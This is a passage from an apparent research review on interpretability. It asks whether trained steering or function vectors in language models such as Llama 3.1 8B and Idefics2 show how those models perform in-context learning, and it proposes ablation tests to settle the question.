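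The same study found that a trained vector's effect on the final hidden state is close to linear. The researchers fitted a matrix $W$ such that adding $\theta$ at layer $\ell$ shifts every query's final state by about $W\theta$. A vector built from that matrix and the label words worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. This need not contradict the evidence that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation, because the test used film reviews, where every answer is "positive" or "negative". The fitted shift is the same for every query, so it can make the model choose between two labels that it already ranks sensibly, but it couldn't raise "Rome" for Italy and "Paris" for France.

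Ding and colleagues found something similar in Idefics2. Before they added any vector, the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, although the model almost never produced it. The readout vector alone made the model answer, and most of its effect was common to all prompts.

Training would give stronger evidence of which vector the model uses if it always arrived at the same vector and that vector resembled the extracted one. The study that trained a single vector repeated the training five times for each task. Vectors for the same task were more alike than vectors for different tasks, but in Llama 3.1 8B the resemblance was only moderate. Several fairly different vectors can evidently do the same job, so finding one doesn't identify the one the model uses. The study also reports that the trained vectors move the hidden states towards those of an in-context run,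 but it judges this by how well the states decode to the right label, which would improve with any vector that produces right answers.

A further test of whether the model needs the trained direction would be to remove it from the hidden states of an ordinary in-context run and see whether accuracy falls. Researchers could also train vectors for tasks that the model fails to learn from demonstrations. If training succeeds just as often on those tasks, its success on antonyms is no evidence about how the model learns antonyms from examples.
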